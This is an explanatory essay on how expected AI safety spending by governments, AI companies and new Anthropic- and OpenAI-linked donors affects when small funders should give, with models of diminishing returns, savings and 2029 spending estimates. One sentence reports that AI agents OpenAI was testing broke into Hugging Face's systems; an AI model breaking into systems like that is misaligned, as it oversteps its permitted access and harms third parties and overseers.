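# How expected safety spending by governments and AI companies affects when today's small funders should act

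## Why money that arrives later matters to those who spend now

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, either because its developers fail to control it or because people misuse it. For years, a few philanthropic donors paid for much of this research. Governments, AI companies and people whose wealth comes from those companies may soon spend far more on it. That prospect changes how much a dollar or a year of work achieves today, and donors don't always correctly predict whether it achieves more or less.

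The early funders are small only compared with what may follow. The best known is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Others include individual donors who give from their salaries and researchers who contribute years of work rather than money. Their efforts already matter to the companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

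A *late entrant* is a large actor whose safety spending is small now but likely to be large later. Governments are the biggest candidates. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, points out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that public treasuries hold far more than even the new philanthropic fortunes. Yet the American and British AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview reported by TNW. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, but Berger warns that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". The third group is donors enriched by those companies, chiefly the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and employees. Berger expects such wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving across all causes, though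 he stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

### A two-year example and the terms it needs

Jeff Kaufman, a donor who also runs an early-warning project for engineered pandemics, gives a simple example in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). He imagines that others will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, while he has $200,000 that he can split evenly between the two years or give all now. He prefers to give it all now because the second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's funding but only 1% to next year's. Economists call spending a larger share of a budget early *front-loading*. These percentages are enough to justify front-loading only under certain assumptions.

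The *marginal value* of money or work is the extra good done by one more dollar, or one more year of work, given everything else that people spend. It can be tiny even when the total good is large. If a company would have hired a researcher anyway, a grant that pays her salary has a marginal value near zero, however important her results.

Under *diminishing returns*, each further dollar achieves less than the last. The first grants in a new field can go to its most promising projects, and later grants have to go to projects earlier funders passed over. This is often modeled with *logarithmic returns*, where each doubling of total resources adds the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as going from $10 million to $20 million, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 divided by total resources.

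Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defends this assumption for problems of unknown difficulty. Suppose that solving a problem might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold band of that range. Raising the effort from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years gives a one-in-three chance of success. The next one-in-three chance takes ten times as many additional years. The argument is good when the effort needed is uncertain by orders of magnitude, and weaker for tasks with a known cost, such as staffing a testing laboratory. Anschell (2026), in *Preparing for a Flush Future*, uses the same rule more loosely, suggesting that doubling the funding in a cause might make the marginal opportunity half as cost-effective, while conceding that the true rate is hard to estimate.

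A *discount rate* is how much less someone values a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 5% a year, a benefit of 100 that comes next year counts for about 95 now. Part of the rate may reflect risk, since a war or a scandal could ruin a long-term plan before it produces any benefit. Another part may be *time preference*, which is caring less about benefits simply because they come later. Two foundations could agree on every fact about AI and still have different discount rates because one of them gives a life saved in 2040 less weight than a life saved in 2027. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) analyses what happens when funders who differ in this way pay for the same thing. In its simplest cases, the less patient funder pays for everything early and the more patient funder pays for everything later, an outcome known as a *polarised equilibrium*.

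The *hazard rate* is the probability that advanced AI arrives in a given year, given that it has not arrived yet. With a constant hazard rate of 10%, the chance that it does not arrive within five years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A donor who saves money for safety research in the sixth year therefore runs a risk of about 41% that the money comes too late.

Funders also react to one another. *Crowding out* happens when one funder's spending causes another to spend less, as when a foundation pays for a set of safety tests and a government agency that had budgeted for them moves its money elsewhere. *Crowding in* is the opposite, as when early research gives a subject enough academic standing that universities begin to pay for it. The *response coefficient* measures either effect as the change in later funders' spending caused by one extra early dollar. If $100,000 from the foundation leads the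 agency to cut its spending by $40,000, the coefficient is minus 0.4. Full crowding out gives minus 1, and no reaction gives 0.

To use new money well, a field also needs enough people, organisations and vetting ability, which together are called its *absorptive capacity*. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes an example from outside AI. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, looked for what would stop it from growing quickly and found that many recipients would lack phones. In 2026 it raised investment to build a phone supply chain before the new donors appeared.

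### Flow models and stock models

Kaufman's example leaves open whether a dollar this year and a dollar next year go into the same pot.

In a *flow model*, benefit depends on how much people spend in each period, and each period has its own diminishing returns. Advocacy during a legislative session works this way, and so does the payroll of a small team that will disband if its funding lapses. Extra money next year cannot make up for a thin budget this year. Kaufman reasons in these terms. When a reader asked how fast the value of donations falls off, Kaufman replied that the argument was more about smoother funding than about the falling value of the marginal dollar. But a charity gains from smooth funding because each year's spending has its own diminishing returns, so the two are more closely related than the reply implies.

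In a *stock model*, benefit depends on all the research accumulated by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt's calculation has this form because it divides by all the resources a problem will attract before anyone needs the solution. The trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* has the same form. Spending early raises the chance of finishing enough research in time, while saved money earns a return that pays for more research in total.

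In the example, if returns are logarithmic in each year separately, as in the flow model, a marginal dollar achieves roughly ten times as much this year as next. In the stock model, if AI arrives after both years have passed, the charity's research has received $11.2 million under either plan, so diminishing returns give no reason to hurry. The donor might even do better to invest the second $100,000 for a year and give slightly more. There is a reason to hurry if AI could arrive at the end of the first year, because the research would by then have received $1.2 million if the donor gave everything at once and $1.1 million if they held back the second $100,000. The reason to give early therefore depends on the hazard rate in a stock model and on the yearly totals in a flow model.

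AI safety has features of both. Published findings accumulate, but a pure stock model treats money as interchangeable across years, and some research has to proceed in stages that each depend on the last. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this serial depth. It is a reason not to leave all the spending until the end, when even a very large budget could not compress the sequence. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, was less certain of this effect than of any other he discussed, noting that examples from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most. A delay of that length would matter much more if AI is five years away than if it is decades away.

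### Less valuable overall, or more valuable early?

Writers often confuse two questions about the large safety spending expected later. One is whether it lowers the value of safety work relative to other causes a donor might support, such as malaria nets. The other is whether it makes early safety work more valuable than late safety work.

Suppose other funders had planned to give $1 million this year and $1 million next year, and a late entrant then adds $9 million to next year's total. In the flow model, a dollar given this year keeps its value, while a dollar given next year falls to a tenth of its former value. In the stock model, both fall to less than a fifth of their former value, because total funding has risen from $2 million to $11 million. The flow model therefore supports giving this year rather than next, while the stock model, taken alone, supports giving to some other cause.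 The late entrant doesn't make a dollar given this year more valuable in either model.

Kaufman's claim that "Donations now seem more valuable" therefore compares giving now with giving later. It is also a claim about absolute value only where early work raises what the later money can do, for instance by training staff or testing a method that a government then adopts. Kaufman recognises this and singles out donations that prepare organisations to use further funding. Anschell concludes that taking a well-paid job in order to donate will probably matter less in future years, and that money given now may do more than money given later. These can both be true, because the first is about choosing a career and the second is about when to give existing savings.

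### How the question arose

The early discussion concerned labour more than money. In July 2014 Ord asked when people should work on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or comparably permanent catastrophe. His main reason for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that people working decades ahead of a threat may pick the wrong problem or do what mainstream AI researchers would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, whereas effort to attract more people to the field could be worth ten times as much. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which left a long time to wait and recruit.

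The next day, an anonymous commenter argued that the prospect of more researchers later was a reason to start early. If the amount of safety work was growing, someone who worked sooner would do a larger share of the total. This would matter most if AI came in 10 years, before many others had joined, and much less if it came in 50. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued more precisely that many people will be able to work on risks that come late, but only those already at work can address risks that come early. He qualified this argument, and his two simple models, one of which allows early work to lead to more work later, give opposite results.

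For the next decade, the later funders under discussion were mostly hypothetical, though a staff member writing for GiveWell (2016), a charity evaluator, noted that new donors might eventually bring more money to projects that the large foundation of the day overlooked. Kaufman's December 2025 post discussed a specific group of potential donors, the many Anthropic employees sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. A stock-market listing would let these employees sell their shares. Kaufman regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, before Open Philanthropy began to fund it, and did not want to repeat the mistake.

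Readers were doubtful. Michael Dickens recalled the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement, and guessed that there was a 50% chance Anthropic would never go public. Vasco Grilo argued that large funders can also see new money coming, and should shift their own spending towards the leaner years until a dollar does equal good in each. Small donors would then gain little from giving early. There is some evidence of such a shift. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, citing "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", KSL reported. That money was for global health, however, and a foundation can even out spending across years only as far as its own capital allows. If the later funders are many times its size, a dollar will still do more good before they arrive.

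Kaufman followed his own advice. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), he reported that he and his wife had drawn on savings to give away 81% of their 2025 income. His main reason was that transformative AI might come very soon, which would favour early giving even if no new donors appeared. The prospect of later donors was his secondary reason.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, much earlier than Dickens had thought likely. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a company fund that holds 5% of the shares and has no announced timetable for grants. It also reports that employees mostly cannot sell or give away their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal equity and may have to hold some of it until November 2027. According to the company's filing, these pledges are revocable, and the founders have not yet decided who will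 receive the money. A small donor to AI safety can now guess when the new money might start to arrive, but has much less idea how much of it will go to AI safety.

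## How much governments, AI companies and new donors are expected to spend

Estimates of future AI safety money run from tens of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, partly because they count different kinds of money. A government budget is money that officials will spend within a year or so. A commitment, such as the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation promised in 2025, may have no deadline. The largest sums are the value of shares that their owners say they will give away, which changes daily. Most of that wealth will probably go to causes other than AI safety. Forecasters therefore have to guess how much of each sum will be spent and how much of that will pay for safety work.

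### Governments

Governments could afford more than anyone else but have so far budgeted little. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in March 2024 for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models and develops voluntary standards. The European Commission started its AI Office in 2024 with €46.5 million from existing programmes, and Canada promised its safety institute C$50 million over five years.

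The AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act, so part of its budget goes to lawyers and compliance staff who do no safety research. The British figure leaves out the public supercomputers that the institute can use. The four budgets total about $160 million a year, counting all of the European sum and a fifth of the Canadian sum as one year's spending.

That is a tiny amount for a state. Raising the British budget tenfold would cost about £600 million more a year, and the British government spends over £1 trillion. These governments could easily afford to spend more on safety, so how much they spend will depend mostly on political will, which can stay flat for years and then jump after an accident.

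### AI companies

No leading AI company publishes a yearly total for its safety spending. The closest substitute is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which describes how the company divides its computing power (compute). In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate and compute an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on machines, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Only the 6% is clear enough to rely on, because news accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Mint describes it as the safety share of AI-driven research, while EconoTimes'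 *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Applying that six per cent to $5.93 billion gives about $356 million, or roughly $710 million over a full year at the same rate. That is more than four times the combined budgets of the four government bodies.

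The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It treats one week in July as typical. It also assumes that "training, research and internal use" covers the same activities as the research compute behind the 6%. If the first category is broader, the estimate is too high. It omits salaries, which makes it too low. Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and outsiders might classify some of that work as ordinary product development.

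Compute spending is growing so fast that safety spending could rise steeply even if safety's share stayed the same. Compute for training, research and internal use cost Anthropic an estimated $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. If safety had also taken 6% then, its compute spending would have grown from $72 million to $356 million in a year. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and about half of that falls due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, compared with an annualised compute bill of $17.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

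Safety's share of spending could shrink as the total grows, though, and at least one company has fallen short of a safety pledge. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

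Anthropic has enough cash to spend more on safety. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the listing documents, the blogger thezvi thought the company was playing down the danger of AI and its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A prospectus has to reassure investors, so it may not be the best guide to what the company will do. But now that Anthropic has public shareholders, the pressure to hold down such costs will probably grow.

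Outsiders who want an industry-wide figure usually count people instead. They go through team pages, author lists and job profiles, then multiply the headcount by an assumed cost per person. This method misses people who do safety work without publishing, and it doesn't measure how much compute they use. A count published by the writer Stephen McAleese in 2025 found about 1,100 full-time workers across the whole field, roughly 600 of them in technical research, which comes to $440 million a year at an assumed $400,000 each. For comparison, Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

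Companies give much less to outside researchers than they spend internally. In 2023, OpenAI set up a $10 million grant programme for research on controlling very capable AI. The same year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced a safety research fund of just over $10 million, which included money from philanthropists. Anthropic's gifts in 2026 were larger, but few were for safety. Canelakes lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The only one of the four gifts for AI safety was $40 million, or 9% of the $440 million total, to Public First Action, a group that advocates for AI safeguards.

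### Established donors and the OpenAI Foundation

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that includes money for global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement. By an outside tally, its AI safety grants came to about $46 million in 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. They have probably grown since then, as the grant to Redwood alone was $36 million. According to KSL, Berger said in July 2026 that the organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster in response to AI wealth.

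Some of the money behind established philanthropy also depends on the AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit from it personally. If Anthropic's share price collapses, part of the couple's charitable wealth will shrink along with that of the new donors. Treating established and new donors as independent sources of money will therefore underestimate the risk that both give less than expected at the same time.

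The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held a stake of about 26% worth roughly $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a briefing site, puts the stake at about $220 billion, which is 26% of the $852 billion at which private investors valued OpenAI in March 2026. The foundation can't readily spend this wealth because OpenAI is not publicly listed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that it will not list in 2026.

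At the time of the restructuring, the foundation committed $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to "AI resilience", a broad heading for technical work to protect society from AI's harms. It set no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money. If a fifth goes to work that safety researchers would count as AI safety, and the foundation spends it over ten years, that would be $500 million a year, more than three times the combined government budgets above.

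### The Anthropic fortune

Anthropic's offering, priced on 18 November 2026, raised $81.3 billion from the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting every share that would exist if all options and similar rights turned into stock. At that price, the charitable promises of the company, its employees and its founders are worth about $248 billion.

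Anthropic's own part is the Public Benefit Fund, a subsidiary that holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. The board may add up to another 2% of the company each time the value rises by 50%, which would first happen at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic has not yet published details of how it will govern the fund.

The employees' part is more likely to reach AI safety, because individuals choose where their money goes. About half of the staff have pledged shares to charity through a matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch, whose figures Canelakes uses, estimates that employees have pledged $23 billion in stock, which would bring in $53 billion of matching shares at a price of $95. The match therefore averages 2.3 to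 1, so nearly two-thirds of the pledged value must come from longer-serving employees, who will probably direct most of this money.

Anthropic employees may have motives besides generosity for pledging shares to charity. They hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain company matters, and thezvi notes that their votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of shares they have pledged. An employee might pledge to gain a say in how Anthropic operates, without having thought much about which charities to support.

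The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain part. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the latest price private investors had paid to value the seven founders' stock at about $99 billion and their pledge at nearly $80 billion. Less than a month later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, about 40% more, though the founders had promised nothing new. Its value could fall just as quickly, and the founders may change their minds.

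Under the company's voting rules, the founders could give away 80% of their stock without losing control. They jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and each can sell or donate up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing without losing their say in how those votes are cast.

Wider forecasts depend on the same kind of wealth. In a May 2026 blog post, Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy, close to Berger's figure of roughly $40 billion. Donors do not always follow through on such intentions. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier generations did, but he told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed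 to empty the safe".

### When the shares can become gifts

A lock-up agreement stops existing shareholders from selling for a fixed time after a company lists. Anthropic's ends in stages. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 316 million shares could trade on the first day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days, by early February 2027. Up to 1.7 billion more become eligible after the company reports its 2026 results. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, 17 May, whichever is earlier. These are upper limits and include shares held by investors and former staff who may not plan to donate anything.

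Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees were also limited to selling 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American regulators require at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. Someone who wants cash to donate in July 2027 may therefore have to arrange the sale by May.

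Even then, the money may not reach a charity for some time. Many employees will probably put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the recipients later. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year but has no such minimum for donor-advised funds. The 5% rule doesn't apply to the Public Benefit Fund either, because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns.

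The founders already have some cash. Each of the seven planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, and their combined total almost exactly matches the 23.65 million shares that existing shareholders sold. At $83 a share, they would have received about $280 million each before tax, or nearly $2 billion in all. That would be enough to change AI safety funding in 2027 if the founders wanted to. Most of their remaining stock could become available to sell a little before November 2027, after the third-quarter results.

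### When expected money failed to arrive

The closest precedent for expected funding failing to arrive is the FTX Foundation, which was funded by Sam Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives. In February 2022 it launched the Future Fund to support work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term risks. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it might give as much as $1 billion. By September, its website listed about $160 million in grants and investments.

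FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already promised. Within days, a funder that had talked of spending up to $1 billion a year had no money to give. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for several effective altruism projects, also agreed to return about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

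FTX's collapse also disrupted funding that had nothing to do with FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in its work on long-term risks while it reconsidered how good a grant had to be, because the total money available for such work had suddenly shrunk. Donors with savings could have rescued good projects that winter, unlike those who had already spent everything to give before FTX's money arrived.

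Unlike FTX, whose founder received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, Anthropic has large revenues and files accounts with regulators, so a repeat of FTX's 2022 collapse is unlikely. It is easier to imagine donations falling short because the share price halves, the founders delay giving, and most employees give to global health. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17 and had fallen by a tenth two sessions later.

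### How much could total safety spending grow?

The table gathers the main figures, separating money spent or budgeted from commitments and from wealth that its owners might give.

| Source | Amount | Date | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | 2025 | Budget | AI safety and security |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | March 2024 | Budget | Testing and standards |
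| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | 2024 | Initial budget | Enforcing the AI Act, among other work |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | 2024 | Committed | AI safety |
| Anthropic's safety compute | About $710 million a year | First half of 2026 | Spent (estimate) | Whatever Anthropic counts as safety |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $8 billion since 2014 | November 2026 | Spent | All causes |
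| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants | About $46 million | 2023 | Spent (estimate) | AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation's commitment | $25 billion, no deadline | October 2025 | Committed | Health and AI resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $220 billion | March 2026 | Might be given | Undecided beyond the $25 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | 23 November 2026 | Might be given | Undecided |
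| Anthropic employees' pledges and match | About $76 billion | 19 November 2026 | Pledged | Causes the employees choose |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | About $112 billion | 18 November 2026 | Might be given, revocable | Undecided |

These figures support a rough low and high case for yearly safety spending in 2029, though both depend heavily on assumptions. They start from 2026 spending of $0.16 billion by governments, $0.71 billion on safety compute at Anthropic and an assumed $0.15 billion by donors.

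In the low case, government budgets stay flat. Anthropic's total compute triples, but the fraction used for safety falls from 6% to 4%, so safety compute doubles. Anthropic's stock falls to half the offering price, and neither the founders nor the Public Benefit Fund gives anything to AI safety. The employees' pledges and match, worth $66 billion at the offering price, fall to $33 billion. If 2% of that reaches charities each year and 5% of those gifts go to AI safety, the new donors add $33 million a year.

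In the high case, government budgets triple. Anthropic's compute reaches $103 billion a year, 5.8 times its present rate, and safety still gets 6% of it. Established donors double their grants to $0.3 billion. Donors pay out 5% of the $248 billion in Anthropic-related promises each year, as a private foundation would, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, close to AI safety's 9% share of Anthropic's own gifts. That comes to $1.24 billion a year, and the OpenAI Foundation adds the $0.5 billion a year calculated above.

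| Yearly spending, $ billion | 2026 | 2029, low | 2029, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Donors | 0.15 | 0.18 | 2.04 |
| Anthropic's safety compute | 0.71 | 1.42 | 4.08 |
| Total | 1.02 | 1.76 | 6.60 |
| Growth factor for the total | – | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Governments and donors only | 0.31 | 0.34 | 2.52 |
| Growth factor without company compute | – | 1.1 | 8.1 |

The total leaves out OpenAI, Google and every other company, because none of them has disclosed a comparable share. If their safety spending grows at the same rate as Anthropic's, including them would raise the low factor towards 2 and lower the high one towards 5.8.

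For funders of independent researchers, the last row may matter more than the total, since a company's compute is of little use to outsiders. That row also has the wider range, from almost no growth to eightfold. Most of the difference comes from how much of the new wealth its owners release and what fraction of it goes to AI safety. In the high case, each additional tenth of the Anthropic money that goes to safety adds $1.24 billion a year, four times what governments and donors together spend now. If the Anthropic and OpenAI Foundation gifts in the high case were replaced by a tenth of Ransohoff's $37 billion a year, all going to safety, spending outside the companies would grow about fourteenfold.

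## How later spending changes the value of a dollar spent now

If returns are logarithmic, we can convert the two percentages in Kaufman's example, 9% this year and 1% next year, into amounts of benefit. If other funders spend *a* in a year and a donor adds *x*, the gift adds ln((*a* + *x*)/*a*) units of benefit, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling a year's funding adds 0.693 units.

In a flow model where others spend $1 million this year and $10 million next year whatever the donor does, and savings earn nothing, the donor's $200,000 adds 20% to this year's spending if spent now, or 2% to next year's if saved.

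| Plan | Added this year | Added next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all $200,000 now | 0.182 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Give $100,000 each year | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Give all $200,000 next year | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Giving everything now does 1.7 times as much good as splitting the money and nine times as much as waiting. If others gave $1 million in both years, splitting would be slightly better, adding 0.191 compared with 0.182 from giving everything now. The extra $9 million from others in the second year makes splitting worse because it cuts the benefit of the second $100,000 from 0.095 to 0.010.

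### Filling the leanest years first

A donor who can give in any of several years should move money from years where the last dollar does less good to years where it would do more. If returns are logarithmic, the best plan is therefore to give only in the years when others spend least, bringing total spending in each of those years to the same level.

Suppose others will spend $1 million in each of the next three years and $10 million in each of the two after that, and a donor has $3 million. The best plan is to give $1 million in each of the first three years, which doubles each year's funding and adds 3 × ln 2, or 2.08 log units. Giving $0.6 million every year adds 1.53, giving all $3 million in the first year adds 1.39, and splitting it evenly between the last two years adds only 0.28. A donor who expects three lean years therefore shouldn't spend everything in the first.

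Engineers solve the same problem when they divide a fixed amount of transmitting power among communication channels. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, gives each channel's data rate as log(α + *x*), where *x* is the power the channel receives and α is a floor that differs between channels. The best allocation resembles water poured into a tank with an uneven bottom, which fills the deepest parts first and then settles at one level, *L*. For a donor, the height of the bottom in each year is what others spend that year. The donor gives *L* minus that amount, or nothing if others spend more than *L*. The donor's budget determines *L*, which is 2 in the five-year example.

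The donor should give in the fourth year only if they have more than $27 million, the amount needed to raise spending in all three lean years to $10 million. If others' spending grows steadily instead of jumping, giving early is still better, but the money runs out sooner. For example, if others spend $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $16 million in successive years, a donor with $3 million should give $2 million in the first year and $1 million in the second. A donor with less than $1 million should give it all in the first year. Most individual donors are in that position, because their whole budget is too small to raise spending in the leanest year to the level of the next leanest.

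### How fast savings would have to grow

Savings usually earn something, which gives the donor a reason to wait. Let *G* be the factor by which other funders' spending grows before the donor gives, and *R* the factor by which the donor's savings grow in the same time. Let *D* be the weight the donor puts on later benefits, which is about 0.95 for a one-year delay at a discount rate of 5%. A dollar given now achieves 1/*a*, where *a* is what others spend now. A saved dollar becomes *R* dollars, each of which achieves 1/(*G* × *a*), and the donor multiplies the result by *D*. Waiting is better only if

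*R* × *D* > *G*.

In other words, a saved dollar has to grow, net of discounting, by more than other funders' spending grows.

In Kaufman's example *G* is 10, so savings would have to grow tenfold in a year. A stock-market fund that returns 7% a year would take 34 years to do that, even for a donor with no discount rate. Savings don't have to grow as fast when others' spending grows slowly. With a return of 7% and a discount rate of 5%, savings grow by about 2% a year after discounting. In the low case for 2029, governments and donors raise their spending by about 3% a year, so giving now is slightly better for that donor, while a donor with no discount rate would do better to save. In the high case, that spending doubles every year, and no ordinary investment grows nearly that fast.

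Donors may also know more next year about where to give. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay for people who own shares in AI companies, illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose $1 given to a favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 given to it in a year. A donor who had to support that project would wait only for a return above 70%. But a donor who is free to choose might find something better in the meantime. To them, $1.40 to spend on anything next year might be worth as much as $1.70 reserved for the project, so they should wait for any return above 40%. The chance to learn lowers the amount each dollar must grow to by a factor of about 1.2. That matters when the required return is 70%, but hardly at all if others' funding is about to grow tenfold.

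Another commenter on the essay doubted that waiting teaches donors much, arguing that people learn mostly from what others do with the money, so a field that spends less this year will also know less next year. The first commenter gave their own experience as evidence for waiting. They had put money into a donor-advised fund, which can support only registered charities, and later decided that the best opportunities were not registered charities. Someone replied that they had postponed choosing a recipient, and that trying to choose one at the time might have revealed the problem.

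### Donors who hold AI company shares

The people with the strongest reason to wait own assets that have grown far faster than 7% a year. A commenter on the same essay estimated that an investor who bought Nvidia shares in January 2021, half with their own money and half with money borrowed at 5.5% interest, would have earned about 120% a year. A mix of Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, bought the same way, would have returned about 64%. The commenter conceded that both examples benefit from hindsight.

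Some people expect even higher investment returns. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very capable AI, discuss returns of 10 to 100 times for philanthropists who take such AI seriously. They also make the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A tenfold return would exceed the eightfold growth in government and donor spending in the high case for 2029.

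That comparison assumes that the share price has no effect on what others give. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects that the other donors own AI shares too. She imagines someone who could give $1 billion this year, as much as all other philanthropists combined, or wait until the money has grown to $10 billion. By then, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give has grown to $1 trillion a year. Under logarithmic returns, the gift adds 0.693 if made now and 0.010 if made later. The later gift would also have added 0.010 if nobody's shares had risen, so the tenfold return adds nothing to its value. Her $100 billion a year is far above Berger's estimate of $40 billion, but with a smaller figure, the growth in other donors' giving would still cancel the growth in the gift.

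In practice, only some of the later money moves with AI share prices. Suppose others will eventually spend *c* + *k* × *R* a year, where *c* is money that doesn't depend on those prices, *k* is what AI shareholders would give each year at today's prices, and *R* is the factor by which the prices grow. A saved dollar held in the same shares then has a value of *R*/(*c* + *k* × *R*), which rises with the share price but never exceeds 1/*k*. If *k* is larger than what other funders spend each year now, waiting isn't worthwhile however much the share price rises.

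The estimates for 2029 fall on both sides of that line. Governments and donors now spend about $310 million a year on safety. In the high case, gifts from Anthropic's shareholders would total $1.24 billion a year at the offering price, so a dollar kept in Anthropic shares would do at most a quarter of the good of a dollar given now. The low case assumes that far less of the new wealth reaches AI safety, about $66 million a year at the offering price. A donor with no discount rate would then break even if the shares rose only about 27% over three years, or 8% a year. An Anthropic employee deciding whether to hold shares or give the money to AI safety should think harder about how much their colleagues will give to safety than about how far the price will rise.

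*Reasons to sell frontier lab equity* makes a firmer recommendation, that shareholders who want to reduce AI risk sell and donate most of the shares they had set aside for that purpose. Its main argument about timing, which Carol N also makes, is that many other safety donors own "highly correlated (or even the same) equity". The essay describes itself as one-sided, and it was written before Anthropic's listing, at a time when many employees could not sell.

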